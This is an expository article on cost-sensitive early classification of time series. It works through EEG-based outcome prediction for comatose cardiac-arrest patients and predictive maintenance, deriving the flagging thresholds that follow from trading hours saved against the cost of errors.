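# Cost-sensitive early decisions in high-stakes monitoring: weighing time saved against the cost of errors

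## Deciding early while the evidence is still coming in

A system that monitors a patient or a machine receives evidence gradually, and at each moment it can commit to a prediction or wait for more data. Waiting usually makes the prediction more accurate, but it uses up the time that an early prediction would have saved. A stopping rule determines at each moment whether to decide now or keep observing. Statisticians study such rules as optimal stopping, and computer scientists study a special case, the early classification of time series (measurements ordered in time). The problem arises in intensive care, in glucose monitoring for people with diabetes, and in predictive maintenance, where engineers try to replace a part before it fails. In all of these, a wrong decision can do far more harm than an hour or a day of waiting.

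### A patient with 48 hours of monitoring left

Suppose a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and a program processes the recording as it comes in. There are 48 hours of monitoring left. At any moment the program can raise a flag, which predicts the bad outcome, here death, and changes what people do. Each hour between a correct flag and the end of monitoring is worth one unit, so a correct flag now gains 48 units. A wrong flag, on a patient who would have woken up, loses 100 units.

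The value of an hour gained is called the unit-time savings, *s*, the loss from one wrong flag is the misclassification cost, *M*, and the 48 hours are the remaining time, *R*. Dividing *M* by *s* gives the cost ratio, the number of hours that must be saved to offset one error, which here is 100. A flag on this patient can save at most 48 hours, so the program has to be right often enough for the savings from its correct flags to offset the losses from its wrong ones.

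The example follows Shekhar, Elmer and colleagues (2021), in *Benefit-aware Early Prediction of Health Outcomes on Multivariate EEG Time Series*, who had recordings of 24 to 96 hours from 725 comatose patients at one medical centre, 225 of whom woke up. They value an hour saved because it frees the bed and the doctors' time for another patient. They derived a cost ratio of 100 hours from the cost of intensive care and the expected cost of a lawsuit. This ratio reflects the hospital's view of an error, and a patient's relative would surely weigh an error differently.

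Doctors, not the program, act on a flag, and the most serious step they can take is to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Drawing on the 2025 European guidelines, Resuscitation Council UK tells doctors to keep that decision separate from the prognosis, to consider the patient's age, other illnesses, general organ function and preferences, and to allow enough time to talk with relatives. Even so, the prognosis strongly influences the decision. According to the review *Translational approach to assess brain injury after cardiac arrest in preclinical models*, brain injury accounts for two-thirds of deaths after cardiac arrest outside hospital, and most of those deaths follow the withdrawal of treatment because doctors predicted a poor recovery.

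If the program raises no flag, usual care continues. This default action has a benefit of zero by convention, which makes it the baseline for measuring the gains and losses of other choices. A prediction of survival also leaves care unchanged, so it has the same value as no prediction. Hospitals already do something similar. *The neurological phoenix*, a review of post-arrest care, reports that under the 2025 European guidelines, patients with inconclusive test results get prolonged observation.

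The example departs from practice by letting a flag change care at any hour. Resuscitation Council UK allows doctors to draw conclusions about prognosis only 72 hours or more after the heart restarts, partly because lingering sedatives can make a patient's brain look worse than it is. It is not yet known whether the wait is always necessary. Doctors sedate these patients less than they did when cooling the body was standard treatment, and *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (Moseby‐Knappe, Westhall and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of whether a combination of brain scans, EEG, blood tests and bedside examination can predict the outcome from 24 hours after the heart restarts. The protocol still strongly discourages withdrawing treatment on neurological grounds before 72 hours. If the study succeeds, it will show that the information needed for a prognosis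 is available two days sooner, which is about as much time as is at stake in the example.

### Two errors with different prices

A program can flag a patient who would have survived (a false positive) or fail to flag one who then dies (a false negative). In the coma example, a false positive costs 100 units. A false negative loses the hours a flag would have saved, but the patient's outcome is otherwise the same as under usual care. Resuscitation Council UK also treats the two errors unequally. It says predictions of poor recovery need high specificity and precision, but tests for good recovery need not perform as well because a mistaken prediction has less severe consequences.

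Specificity and precision, two common measures of a predictor, are easy to confuse. For example, suppose 60 of 100 patients will die under usual care and 40 will wake up, and two programs flag different numbers of them.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Correct flags, out of 60 deaths | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong flags, out of 40 survivors | 0 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 100% |
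| Specificity | 100% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of the wrong flags | 0 units | 2,000 units |

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the program flags. Specificity is the share of survivors that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct. A doctor who sees a flag needs the positive predictive value, because the doctor doesn't yet know whether the patient will survive.

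In such a table, Moseby‐Knappe and colleagues count patients with an indeterminate prognosis together with those whose tests look good, so a patient with an indeterminate prognosis who later dies is a false negative. This fits the default action, because no one has predicted a poor outcome for either group. To limit false positives, they set the cut-off for one blood marker at 98 percent specificity, at which 2 in 100 patients with a good recovery would still test positive, and they require a second bad sign before they classify the outcome as probably poor. They hypothesize that the combination will produce no false positives.

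Positive predictive value also depends on how common the bad outcome is, and a test on selected data can overstate it. Qiu, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *Primal-Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees*, trained a program to warn of low blood glucose from up to an hour of sensor readings. They aimed for a sensitivity of 95 percent and reached a specificity of about 80 percent. To have enough events to learn from, they raised the share of one-hour windows that preceded an episode to about 30 percent. With that sensitivity and specificity, about two warnings in three would be correct at that share, but only about one in five would be correct if 5 percent of windows preceded an episode.

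Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated program gives patients an 80 percent risk of death, about 80 in 100 of them die. Good ranking is not enough, because a program can rank every patient correctly by risk and still give a 95 percent risk to a group in which 80 percent die. Anyone who flagged 100 patients from that group would expect five wrong flags, a loss of 500 units, but would get twenty, a loss of 2,000.

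### Why accuracy cannot set the moment

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The two programs in the table have the same accuracy, although one makes no wrong flags and the other makes 20. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, which is reasonable only if all errors are equally harmful.

Accuracy also leaves out the time saved. Suppose nine in ten flags are correct and each error counts as a loss of 100 units. If 40 hours of monitoring remain, the nine correct flags save 360 hours, which easily outweighs the one error. If two hours remain, they save only 18 hours, and the flags do more harm than good, even though their accuracy is the same. Because more data usually improves accuracy, someone who cared only about accuracy would tend to wait until the end of the recording, when there is no time left to save.

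Shekhar and colleagues compared methods on hourly EEG data from 218 test patients, scoring each by its total benefit, the savings minus the cost of errors. E2EL, which learns the prediction and when to stop together, was right for 79 percent of patients. M-EDSC, which searches for short telltale patterns in the signals, was right for 78 percent. But the total benefit was −2,600 units for E2EL and +2,497 for M-EDSC. On average, E2EL used the whole recording before deciding, so it saved no time, while M-EDSC used about half. E2EL's loss equals what 26 wrong flags would cost at 100 units each.

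Deciding early isn't enough either. Benefitter, Shekhar and colleagues' own method, used 64 percent of the recording on average, more than M-EDSC did, but achieved a higher benefit, 2,737 units, because 80 percent of its flags were correct, against 69 percent for M-EDSC. The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods, because the researchers tuned them to balance accuracy and earliness but judged them on benefit. The ranking therefore deserves some caution, but the results do show that two programs can differ widely in benefit when their accuracy differs by a single point.

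### Outcomes that are still open and types that are already fixed

When the program predicts the coma patient's outcome, that outcome hasn't happened yet, and the same is true of a failure predicted while a machine is still running. Shekhar and colleagues call this outcome classification. They distinguish it from type classification, in which the answer was settled before the first measurement. Their example is a sensor that identifies an insect, such as a mosquito, from the frequency of its wingbeats. For an engineer, whether a pump will break down this month is an outcome, while the fault causing its present vibration is a type.

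There is a natural default action only when the outcome is still open. Care continues, or the machine keeps running, unless somebody has reason to intervene. The outcomes in the data also depend on that default, because the patients received usual care and it helped those who survived. The program therefore learns to predict death under usual care rather than death regardless of what anyone does.

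In the insect problem, mistaking a mosquito for a fly or a fly for a mosquito spoils the count, perhaps to different degrees, and an early answer of either kind saves the sensor's battery. Each label therefore needs its own savings and its own penalty for errors. If the program never flags the coma patient, Shekhar and colleagues record a prediction of survival, but if it never names the insect, they record the insect as unclassified because the evidence was insufficient for any label.

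Which error is worse depends on the application, whatever the default action is. In the coma example, a wrong flag is worse. In maintenance, a missed fault is often worse. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) points out that overlooking a critical fault can cost much more than a needless repair. Even acting on a correct warning has a cost in maintenance, because replacing a part early wastes its remaining working life.

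The distinction also matters for judging the research. According to Shekhar and colleagues, most of the standard test data for early classification pose type problems and come without any real penalty for errors or delay. Success on these data is evidence that a program can recognise a pattern from its beginning, but much weaker evidence that anyone should act on an early prediction of death.

### From wartime inspection to the price of delay

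Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University developed sequential testing during the Second World War for industrial quality control, where an inspector who examines items one at a time can often stop well before reaching a sample size fixed in advance. Alan Turing independently worked out a similar approach at Bletchley Park for breaking the Enigma cipher. Wald's test stops when the evidence crosses one of two limits, which the user sets from the error rates they can tolerate. As Dachraoui, Bondu and Cornuéjols (2015) observe in *Early Classification of Time Series as a Non-Myopic Sequential Decision Making Problem*, the test does not take the cost of delay into account.

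Early classification of time series began in the 2000s. Renault and colleagues credit a 2004 paper with introducing it, while Xing, Pei and Yu, in their 2009 paper *Early Prediction on Time Series*, credit one from 2002. Xing and colleagues were motivated by an earlier study of newborns in intensive care, which found abnormal heartbeat patterns 24 hours before doctors diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their method looks for the shortest opening stretch of a series after which its closest matches in the training data stop changing. On a benchmark of recorded hand movements, it used 47 percent of each series on average and was right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for the same kind of classifier using the full series. Judging whether saving about half the time justifies losing almost five points of accuracy requires putting a value on both.

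In 2015, Dachraoui and colleagues added an explicit delay cost to the cost of misclassification and let the best decision time depend on the individual series. Many earlier methods had cited earliness as their purpose but simply waited until the program was confident enough. Others did count the cost of delay, but mostly used it to fix one decision time for every series. Delay cost and savings measure the same quantity, since an hour spent waiting is an hour not saved. Renault and Cornuéjols (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, still minimise the sum of the delay and misclassification costs.

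Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, doubted that the methods in any of the field's dozens of papers could ever work in a real-world setting. They blamed the algorithms less than the problem statement, which they considered so vague that methods with near-perfect test results would still produce large numbers of false alarms in use. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, replied that the criticism rested largely on misunderstandings.

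The two camps agree on one technical point. Renault and colleagues report that in 71 percent of the reference datasets, each series had been rescaled using its overall mean and spread, which can't be known until the series is complete, so information from the future can leak into the test. The complaint about vagueness applies more strongly to the benchmark of hand movements than to the coma patient, where the flag, the default action and both penalties are at least stated and open to dispute.

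## How savings and errors are put into one sum

Saved hours and wrong flags can be added together if both are valued in the same unit and measured from the same starting point. Shekhar and colleagues start from the default action, which is usual care, so a flag has a benefit only if it leaves the hospital better off than usual care would.

### The benefit of a single flag

Let *L* be the length of a patient's recording in hours and *t* the hour when the program raises a flag. The remaining time is *L* − *t*, and the savings are *S*(*t*) = (*L* − *t*)*s*. A wrong flag also incurs the misclassification cost *M*.

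| | No flag | Flag at hour *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Patient would die under usual care | 0 | (*L* − *t*)*s* |
| Patient would wake up | 0 | (*L* − *t*)*s* − *M* |

Suppose the coma patient's recording will last 72 hours and 24 have passed, leaving 48. A correct flag scores 48 units, and a wrong one scores 48 − 100 = −52. (The loss of 100 units in the first version of the example was *M* alone, without the saved hours.) Nobody knows yet whether a flag would be correct, so the program has to weigh the two outcomes by their probabilities. At an 80 percent risk of death, the expected benefit of a flag is 0.8 × 48 − 0.2 × 52 = 28 units.

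Counting every outcome from the same baseline prevents an easy bookkeeping mistake, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found in the costs published with a set of German credit data. Those costs are 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Suppose a bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It gains 1 on the repaid loan, loses 5 on the default and earns nothing on the two refusals, so it is down 4. If all four customers had borrowed and repaid, it would be up 4. The difference is 8, but it comes to 6 under the published costs, because they include the profit on a loan when the bank forgoes it but not when the bank earns it.

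This mistake wouldn't change any single lending decision, since it shifts the values of both options for a good customer by the same amount. But it makes the total wrong, and a hospital needs the total to judge whether a program is worth using. A hospital could make a worse mistake by adding 48 units for each flagged death and also subtracting 48 units for the hours lost with each missed death. This would count the same hours twice and overstate the benefit of flags.

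### Why a wrong flag gets credit for the hours

The oddest entry in the table credits the hospital with saving 48 hours when a wrong flag leads it to give up on a patient who would have woken up. The reasoning is that the savings come from the action, which is the same whether or not the prediction is true. Elkan notes that refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the customer would have repaid. Likewise, if doctors withdraw treatment after a flag, the bed becomes free even if the flag was wrong. *Early EEG for outcome prediction of postanoxic coma*, a study of 430 patients, estimated hospital costs by assuming that doctors would withdraw treatment when the EEG predicted a poor outcome. If savings are counted this way, *M* has to cover everything else lost through a wrong flag, above all the patient's life, and the expected cost of a lawsuit is a poor measure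 of that loss.

But doctors may keep treating a wrongly flagged patient, perhaps because a second test contradicts the flag or the family asks for more time. If the patient then stays in the bed as before and wakes up, no hours are saved and the entry should be −*M*. *M* should also be smaller, because it now covers a family's distress and some extra tests instead of a death. The entry should therefore include saved hours if *M* represents a death, but not if it represents an error that was caught. Even a correct flag saves nothing if it doesn't change care, which is a real possibility. *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring* found that introducing the monitoring altered neither the course of care nor its cost.

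With *M* held at 100, counting time saved by wrong flags can change the decision. For a patient with 48 hours left and a 60 percent risk of death, the expected benefit is 48 − 0.4 × 100 = 8 units if wrong flags also count as saving time, so the program should flag. If only correct flags count, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 48 − 0.4 × 100 = −11.2 units, so it shouldn't.

Whether the sum counts time saved by wrong flags can reverse the ranking of two programs. In the earlier comparison, Program A made 40 correct flags and no wrong ones, while Program B made 60 correct and 20 wrong. If 60 hours remain at each flag, A scores 2,400 units either way. B scores 2,800 if the sum counts the time saved by its wrong flags and 1,600 if it doesn't.

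Crediting the hours saved can also give a wrong flag a positive score. With 120 hours left, a wrong flag would score 120 − 100 = 20 units, so flagging would beat the default for every patient, whatever the EEG showed. Elkan calls costs reasonable only if labelling a case wrongly always costs more than labelling it correctly. If that fails for one class, the best policy is to give everybody the same label. The longest recording in the coma data is 96 hours, just too short for this to happen.

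Shekhar and colleagues suggest setting both *s* and *M* to 1 for test data with no real costs. If time is counted in steps, that would reward an immediate answer, right or wrong, on almost any series. Their own benchmark tests used cost ratios between half and twice the length of the longest series. At the low end, a wrong answer given in the first half of the longest series still scores above zero.

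### From the table to a training target

Benefitter, the method that Shekhar and colleagues published in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* in 2023, calculates the net benefit that a flag would have had at each hour of old recordings, whose outcomes and lengths are known. Neither is known at the bedside, so a neural network learns to estimate the net benefit at each hour from the data available up to then.

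For a patient who died after 72 hours of recording, the targets fall from 71 units at hour 1 to 0 at hour 72. For a patient who woke up and whose recording lasted 60 hours, they fall from −41 at hour 1 to −100 at hour 60. These two recordings give 132 training examples, each pairing the opening stretch of a recording (a prefix) with a benefit. The examples overlap heavily, so they hold far less information than 132 separate patients would. The training set had 507 patients, with 107 signals each.

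The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes in the measurements one step at a time and updates an internal summary. It can therefore handle recordings of any length and produce a new estimate as each hour's data arrive. The summary tends to lose early details over a long recording, so Shekhar and colleagues added attention, a mechanism that gives each past hour a weight and feeds the heavily weighted hours back into the estimate. In one patient, the program raised its flag at hour 4. When the researchers ran the network on to hour 23, it still gave more weight to the start of the recording, where the EEG's amplitude had risen and fallen sharply. They hope such weights will help doctors judge a flag, but the weights show only which hours influenced the estimate, not whether that influence made medical sense.

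Training minimises the squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated and the actual benefit. The best estimate under squared error is the mean. Suppose five patients with 48 hours left have indistinguishable recordings so far, and four of them later die. Their targets are 48, 48, 48, 48 and −52, with a mean of 28, which is the expected benefit at an 80 percent risk. In general, a perfectly trained network would output

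expected benefit = *s* × (expected remaining time) − *M* × (probability of waking up).

The output therefore mixes a forecast of the outcome with a forecast of the length of stay. A patient with 33 hours left and a 95 percent risk of death also has an expected benefit of 28 units. A doctor would surely want to tell the two patients apart, but can't do so from this number alone.

The program flags at the first hour when the estimate is above zero. If that never happens, the default prediction of survival counts as made at hour *L*. This simple rule is sensitive to noise, because in a 72-hour recording the estimate has 72 chances to rise above zero by error, and one is enough to trigger a flag. The researchers' data preparation would also have to change for live use. They filled gaps in the signals by drawing a straight line between the readings before and after, which can't be done during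 a live gap because the later reading doesn't exist yet.

Only the sign of the estimate matters for the decision. Scott, in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, studies the general problem, where costs differ from case to case and the task is to find the cases whose expected value exceeds a given level. Minimising squared error is an indirect way to do this, because it penalises an estimate of 60 for a true value of 40 as heavily as an estimate of 10 for a true value of −10, although only the second leads to a mistaken flag. Scott gives conditions under which training towards the best possible result on such a substitute also brings the expected cost of the decisions towards its minimum.

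### Delay cost is the same sum with the sign reversed

Most other researchers in early classification add up costs and minimise them. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) uses a misclassification cost *C*ₘ(*ŷ*|*y*), the price of predicting *ŷ* when the truth is *y*, plus a delay cost *C*_d(*t*) that never falls as time passes. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) has the same sum. If every hour of waiting costs *s*, then *C*_d(*t*) = *st*. A correct flag at hour *t* costs *st* and a wrong one costs *M* + *st*. Subtracting each from *sL*, the cost of waiting until the end, gives

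*sL* − *st* = (*L* − *t*)*s*

*sL* − (*M* + *st*) = (*L* − *t*)*s* − *M*

These are the two entries for a flag in the benefit table. The program's decision does not affect *sL*, so a flag's cost is lowest at the same hour that its benefit is greatest.

The two sums part company when the program predicts survival. The additive cost usually treats survival as a prediction like any other, which the program can announce at any hour and which stops the clock. For the 72-hour recording, with a decision at hour 24 and a cost of 100 for either error, the figures are:

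| Prediction at hour 24 | Outcome | Additive cost | 72 minus that cost | Benefit according to Shekhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dies | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Death | Wakes up | 124 | −52 | −52 |
| Survival | Wakes up | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| Survival | Dies | 124 | −52 | 0 |

Two changes reconcile the lower two rows. A prediction of survival must cost the full 72 hours, because the patient stays in bed and the hospital saves nothing. A missed death must add no cost beyond those hours. Both rows then cost 72 units, which leaves a benefit of zero. When the cost of delay depends on the prediction or the true outcome, Renault and colleagues replace the two terms with a single cost *C*ₘ(*ŷ*|*y*, *t*), although they keep the simpler form in their own experiments.

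The penalty for a missed death is a judgement about harm. A patient the program fails to flag gets usual care, so a penalty of zero is defensible here. Researchers by default penalise both kinds of error equally, which would mean 100 units for a missed death as well. If a patient has 48 hours left and a 30 percent risk of death, and waiting would reveal nothing more, a flag then has an expected benefit of 48 − 70 = −22 units, and no flag has −30. The program should therefore flag the patient, even though the patient will probably wake up. With a penalty of zero for missed deaths, no flag is worth 0, so the program does not flag the patient.

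Qiu and colleagues treat sensitivity, specificity and the expected cost of observation as three separate goals, without fixing their relative importance in advance. They look for rules that can't improve on one goal without losing on another. But to find such a rule, they give the goals non-negative weights and optimise the weighted sum, which sets their relative importance after all. A hospital that insists on 95 percent sensitivity has in effect chosen a weight for missed cases, even if nobody has written it down.

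### Prices that vary with the hour or the label

A constant value per hour is convenient but not necessary, because Benefitter accepts any savings function *S*(*t*). Savings still correspond to delay cost if *C*_d(*t*) = *S*(0) − *S*(*t*). Suppose a ward can refill a bed only after the morning round. A flag at 2 a.m. then saves no more than one at 7 a.m., so waiting five hours for more data loses no savings. When savings aren't linear in time, the cost ratio *M*/*s* no longer equals a single length of time, because the value of an hour depends on when it occurs.

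The cost of delay can also rise faster the longer the delay lasts. Renault and colleagues tested nine published methods with a delay cost that rose exponentially and a missed anomaly that cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. A method called Economy did best overall. It uses the actual costs of delay and error to compare the expected cost of deciding now with that of deciding later. A much simpler rule, which predicts as soon as its confidence passes a fixed threshold, did surprisingly well. The delay cost rose steeply only after about 60 percent of the series had passed, and the simple rule had generally made its prediction by then. A delay cost that rose sharply near the start would have been a harder test for it.

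In type problems, such as identifying an insect from its wingbeat, every correct label has a benefit of (*L* − *t*)*s*. Mistaking the first species for the second reduces this by *M*₁₂, and the reverse mistake reduces it by *M*₂₁. If the two penalties are equal, the entries match those of the additive cost with equal penalties. Benefitter trains one network per label and assigns a label when its estimated benefit is positive and exceeds the others by a set margin. Without the margin, several labels could qualify at once early in a recording, when much battery life can still be saved.

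### Replacing a part before it fails

In maintenance, the default is usually to run a machine until it breaks down. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (2018) calculates savings against this default, using realistic but invented prices. A breakdown costs $99, made up of $32 to process the ticket, $51 for service and $16 for downtime. A visit prompted by a warning costs $55 whether or not the device was about to fail. The total savings are therefore $44 for each correct warning, minus $55 for each false alarm. A missed fault adds nothing to this sum because it costs the same $99 as it would under the default. The cost of a breakdown affects the total only through the savings from correct warnings.

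That sum leaves out time, but Shekhar and colleagues outline a version that includes it, assuming that a predicted failure leads to replacement. A correct warning saves the cost of the breakdown, minus the cost of the replacement and the value of the working life left in the old part. A false alarm costs the replacement plus the lost working life. Suppose a breakdown costs 100 units, a planned replacement costs 20, and each day of working life is worth 1. If a pump is going to fail in 30 days, replacing it today gains 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 units, while replacing it on the day before it fails gains 79. One day later the pump has failed and the gain is zero. Each day of waiting therefore adds to the gain until the pump breaks down, whereas for the coma patient each hour before a correct flag is a loss.

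Charging for both the new part and the unused life of the old one can count the same loss twice, because the new part comes with a working life of its own. In *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by dividing the average cost of a replacement by the average life of a part. Suppose every pump would fail on day 100, a failure costs 100 units, and a planned replacement costs 20. Running the pumps to failure costs 100/100 = 1 unit a day, replacing them on day 70 costs 20/70, or about 0.29, and replacing them on day 99 costs about 0.20. The day-70 policy costs more than the day-99 policy only because it replaces pumps more often. Kamariotis and colleagues score a predictor by how far its daily cost exceeds that of a perfect policy, which replaces each part at the last opportunity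 before it fails. If that opportunity is day 99, the day-70 policy costs 41 percent more than the perfect one.

An early warning may still be useful if it leads to something other than immediate replacement. Kamariotis and colleagues also consider parts that have to be ordered. Ordering late risks leaving the machine without a spare, while ordering early leaves the spare in stock. *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022) deals with monitoring that has no fixed end, and counts time backwards from the event to be predicted. The best prediction comes long before the event if the delay cost is high, but waiting until the event is close does no harm if that cost is low.

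Another way to account for time is to build it into the labels. Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *SCANIA Component X dataset*, released sensor and repair records for one engine part in a fleet of trucks. Competitors had to place each truck in one of five classes, from 0 for the least degraded part to 4 for the most. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) lists the costs. A prediction that is too high costs 7 to 10, depending on how many classes it is off by. One that is too low costs from 200, for an error of one class, to 500, for placing a class 4 part in class 0. A warning that comes too late counts as a prediction that is too low, so there is no separate term for delay.

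Dimidov and colleagues tried three families of models on 5,045 test trucks. The best family had an average total cost of about 38,800 and a balanced accuracy (the average share of each class it got right) of 25 percent, where guessing would give 20. Putting every truck in class 4, which treats the whole fleet as about to fail, would cost at most 10 per truck, or 50,450 in all, so the best family saved at most 23 percent by comparison. The total cost isn't enough to tell whether it also beat running the trucks until they broke down, because costs are measured relative to perfect prediction. That comparison would need the cost of putting every truck in class 0.

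## How the ratio of error cost to hourly savings sets the threshold

With 48 hours left and a cost ratio of 100 hours, a patient with a 60 percent risk of death is worth flagging if wrong flags also save time, but not if only correct flags do. Each way of counting has its own threshold probability, the predicted risk above which a flag is worth more than the default action, and 60 percent falls between the two. Both thresholds follow from the misclassification cost *M*, the unit-time savings *s* and the remaining time *R*, provided the choice is between flagging now and never flagging. (Waiting a few hours and then deciding is a third option, with a value of its own.)

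### Deriving the two thresholds

Let *p* be the patient's risk of death under usual care. If wrong flags save time too, a flag saves *R* hours for certain and costs *M* with probability 1 − *p*:

expected benefit = *Rs* − (1 − *p*)*M*

This is positive when 1 − *p* is smaller than *Rs*/*M*, so the program should flag when

*p* > 1 − *R*/(*M*/*s*).

If only correct flags save time, the hours count only with probability *p*:

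expected benefit = *pRs* − (1 − *p*)*M*

This is positive when *p*(*M* + *Rs*) is greater than *M*. Dividing through by *s* gives the second rule, which is to flag when

*p* > (*M*/*s*)/(*M*/*s* + *R*).

Both rules depend on *M* and *s* only through the cost ratio. A hospital that values an hour at $200 and an error at $20,000 has the same thresholds as one that values them at $500 and $50,000, because both have a ratio of 100 hours. A hospital can therefore decide how many hours of freed intensive care would make up for one wrong flag, instead of putting a price on the flag. This is no easier, but doctors and relatives can at least argue about it. The ratio and the remaining time must be in the same unit (125 days is 3,000 hours).

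With 48 hours left, the thresholds are:

| Cost ratio | Wrong flags also save time | Only correct flags save time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | below zero: flag everyone | 0.45 |
| 100 hours | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 300 hours | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3,000 hours | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dispute over whether a wrong flag saves time matters a great deal when an error counts as a loss of 100 hours, but hardly at all when it counts as 3,000, because a 48-hour credit barely reduces the larger loss. At 100 hours, the limit for flagging a patient is a 48 percent chance of waking up under the first rule, which credits wrong flags with the time saved, and 32 percent under the second, which doesn't. At 3,000 hours, the limit under either rule is about one wrong flag in 63.

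### When the rule flags everyone

At a ratio of 40 hours, the first formula gives 1 − 48/40 = −0.2. Every risk is above this negative threshold, so the rule flags even a patient who is certain to wake up. By this calculation, the hospital gains 48 units from that flag and loses 40, for a net gain of 8.

These prices fail Elkan's test of reasonable costs, as they did in the earlier example with 120 hours left, so no improvement in the predictor can change the decision. The prices are wrong because either *M* leaves out most of the harm a wrong flag causes, or the hospital shouldn't count the hours as saved when a flag is wrong.

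Raising *M* until the threshold is no longer negative doesn't solve the problem. At a ratio of 49 hours, the threshold is 0.02, and the rule still flags patients with a 98 percent chance of waking up. The problem is worst at the start of the recording, when the most time remains and the program has the least evidence. A program that flags at the first opportunity would flag every patient in the first hour.

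The second formula can't produce this result, because a wrong flag always loses the whole of *M*. But its threshold of 0.45 at a ratio of 40 hours still allows a flag on a patient who is more likely to wake up than to die. Acting on the less likely possibility can be rational, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. But the bank can approve the payment later, whereas nobody can undo the withdrawal of life support, so for the coma patient a threshold below one half is a good reason to reject the ratio that produced it.

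### The threshold rises as time runs out

A flag raised late saves few hours, so it has to be more reliable. With a ratio of 100 hours, the two thresholds rise from 0.52 and 0.68 with 48 hours left to 0.88 and 0.89 with 12 hours left, and both are 0.99 with one hour left.

Suppose a patient's risk stays at 80 percent. If wrong flags also save time, the patient qualifies for a flag until 20 hours remain. If only correct flags save time, the patient qualifies until 25 hours remain. After that, the same risk no longer justifies a flag, because the time a flag could save no longer outweighs the expected cost of an error. New evidence can lead to a late flag only if it raises the predicted risk faster than the threshold rises.

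A fixed threshold, like the one in the simple rule Renault and colleagues tested, does not adjust for this change. If the hospital's ratio is 100 hours, a fixed threshold of 0.8 is too strict with 48 hours left and too lenient with 12.

At a ratio of 3,000 hours, the correct threshold under the first formula rises from 0.984 at 48 hours before the end to 0.9997 at one hour before. The increase is small, but it reduces the tolerated share of wrong flags by a factor of 48, the same factor as at a ratio of 100. A program that kept the threshold at 0.984 and flagged a patient with a 98.4 percent risk in the last hour would gain one unit and lose an expected 48.

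### Adding a cost for missed cases

So far a missed death has cost nothing beyond the hours that a flag would have saved. In maintenance, and in any setting where a flag leads to treatment, missing a case does further harm. Let *F* be the cost of that harm. A correct flag avoids it, so the benefit of a correct flag rises from *Rs* to *Rs* + *F*, and the default action keeps its benefit of zero. The thresholds become

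(*M*/*s* − *R*)/(*M*/*s* + *F*/*s*) if wrong flags also save time, and

(*M*/*s*)/(*M*/*s* + *F*/*s* + *R*) if only correct flags do.

With 48 hours left and a cost ratio of 100 hours, setting the cost of a missed case at 20 hours lowers the thresholds from 0.52 and 0.68 to 0.43 and 0.60. If the costs of a missed case and a wrong flag are equal, the thresholds fall to 0.26 and 0.40. Equal penalties therefore led to a flag on the earlier patient, whose risk of death was only 30 percent but still above the 0.26 threshold.

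All these formulas are cases of one general rule. Let *G* be what a flag gains, compared with no flag, when the bad outcome is coming, and let *L* be what it loses when it isn't. Flagging is worthwhile when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

For the coma patient, *G* is *Rs*, and *L* is either *M* − *Rs* or *M*. Elkan derives the rule from a table of four costs, one for each combination of prediction and truth. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the decision, so a single number is enough to settle it. Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021), in *To Do or Not to Do*, write the rule in terms of profit. Doctors had a version of it long before machine learning researchers did. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, trace the "therapeutic threshold" to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

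Rothblum and Yona also repeat a worked example for colorectal cancer. A missed cancer scores −100, a cancer found early scores −11, and a needless intervention, with its risk of bleeding or a perforated colon, scores −1. Acting therefore gains 89 if the patient has cancer and loses 1 if not, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1 percent. In the earlier maintenance example, a correct warning saved $44 and a false alarm cost $55, so the threshold was 55/99, or 56 percent. When *L* and *G* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which maximises accuracy.

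The threshold can also differ from case to case, as it does for patients with different amounts of time left. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a payment earns 2 percent if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the risk of fraud is above 40 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 percent. A larger payment lowers the threshold, just as more remaining time does, because a correct refusal saves more.

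### Why the formula needs calibrated risks

The thresholds apply to the true risk, but the program can only estimate it. In the earlier example, an overconfident program gives 100 patients a 95 percent risk of death, although only 80 of them die. If the cost ratio is 300 hours, 48 hours are left, and wrong flags also save time, the threshold is 0.84, so the program flags all 100. Based on its estimate, the expected gain is 48 − 0.05 × 300 = 33 units per patient, but the actual result is 48 − 0.2 × 300 = −12 units.

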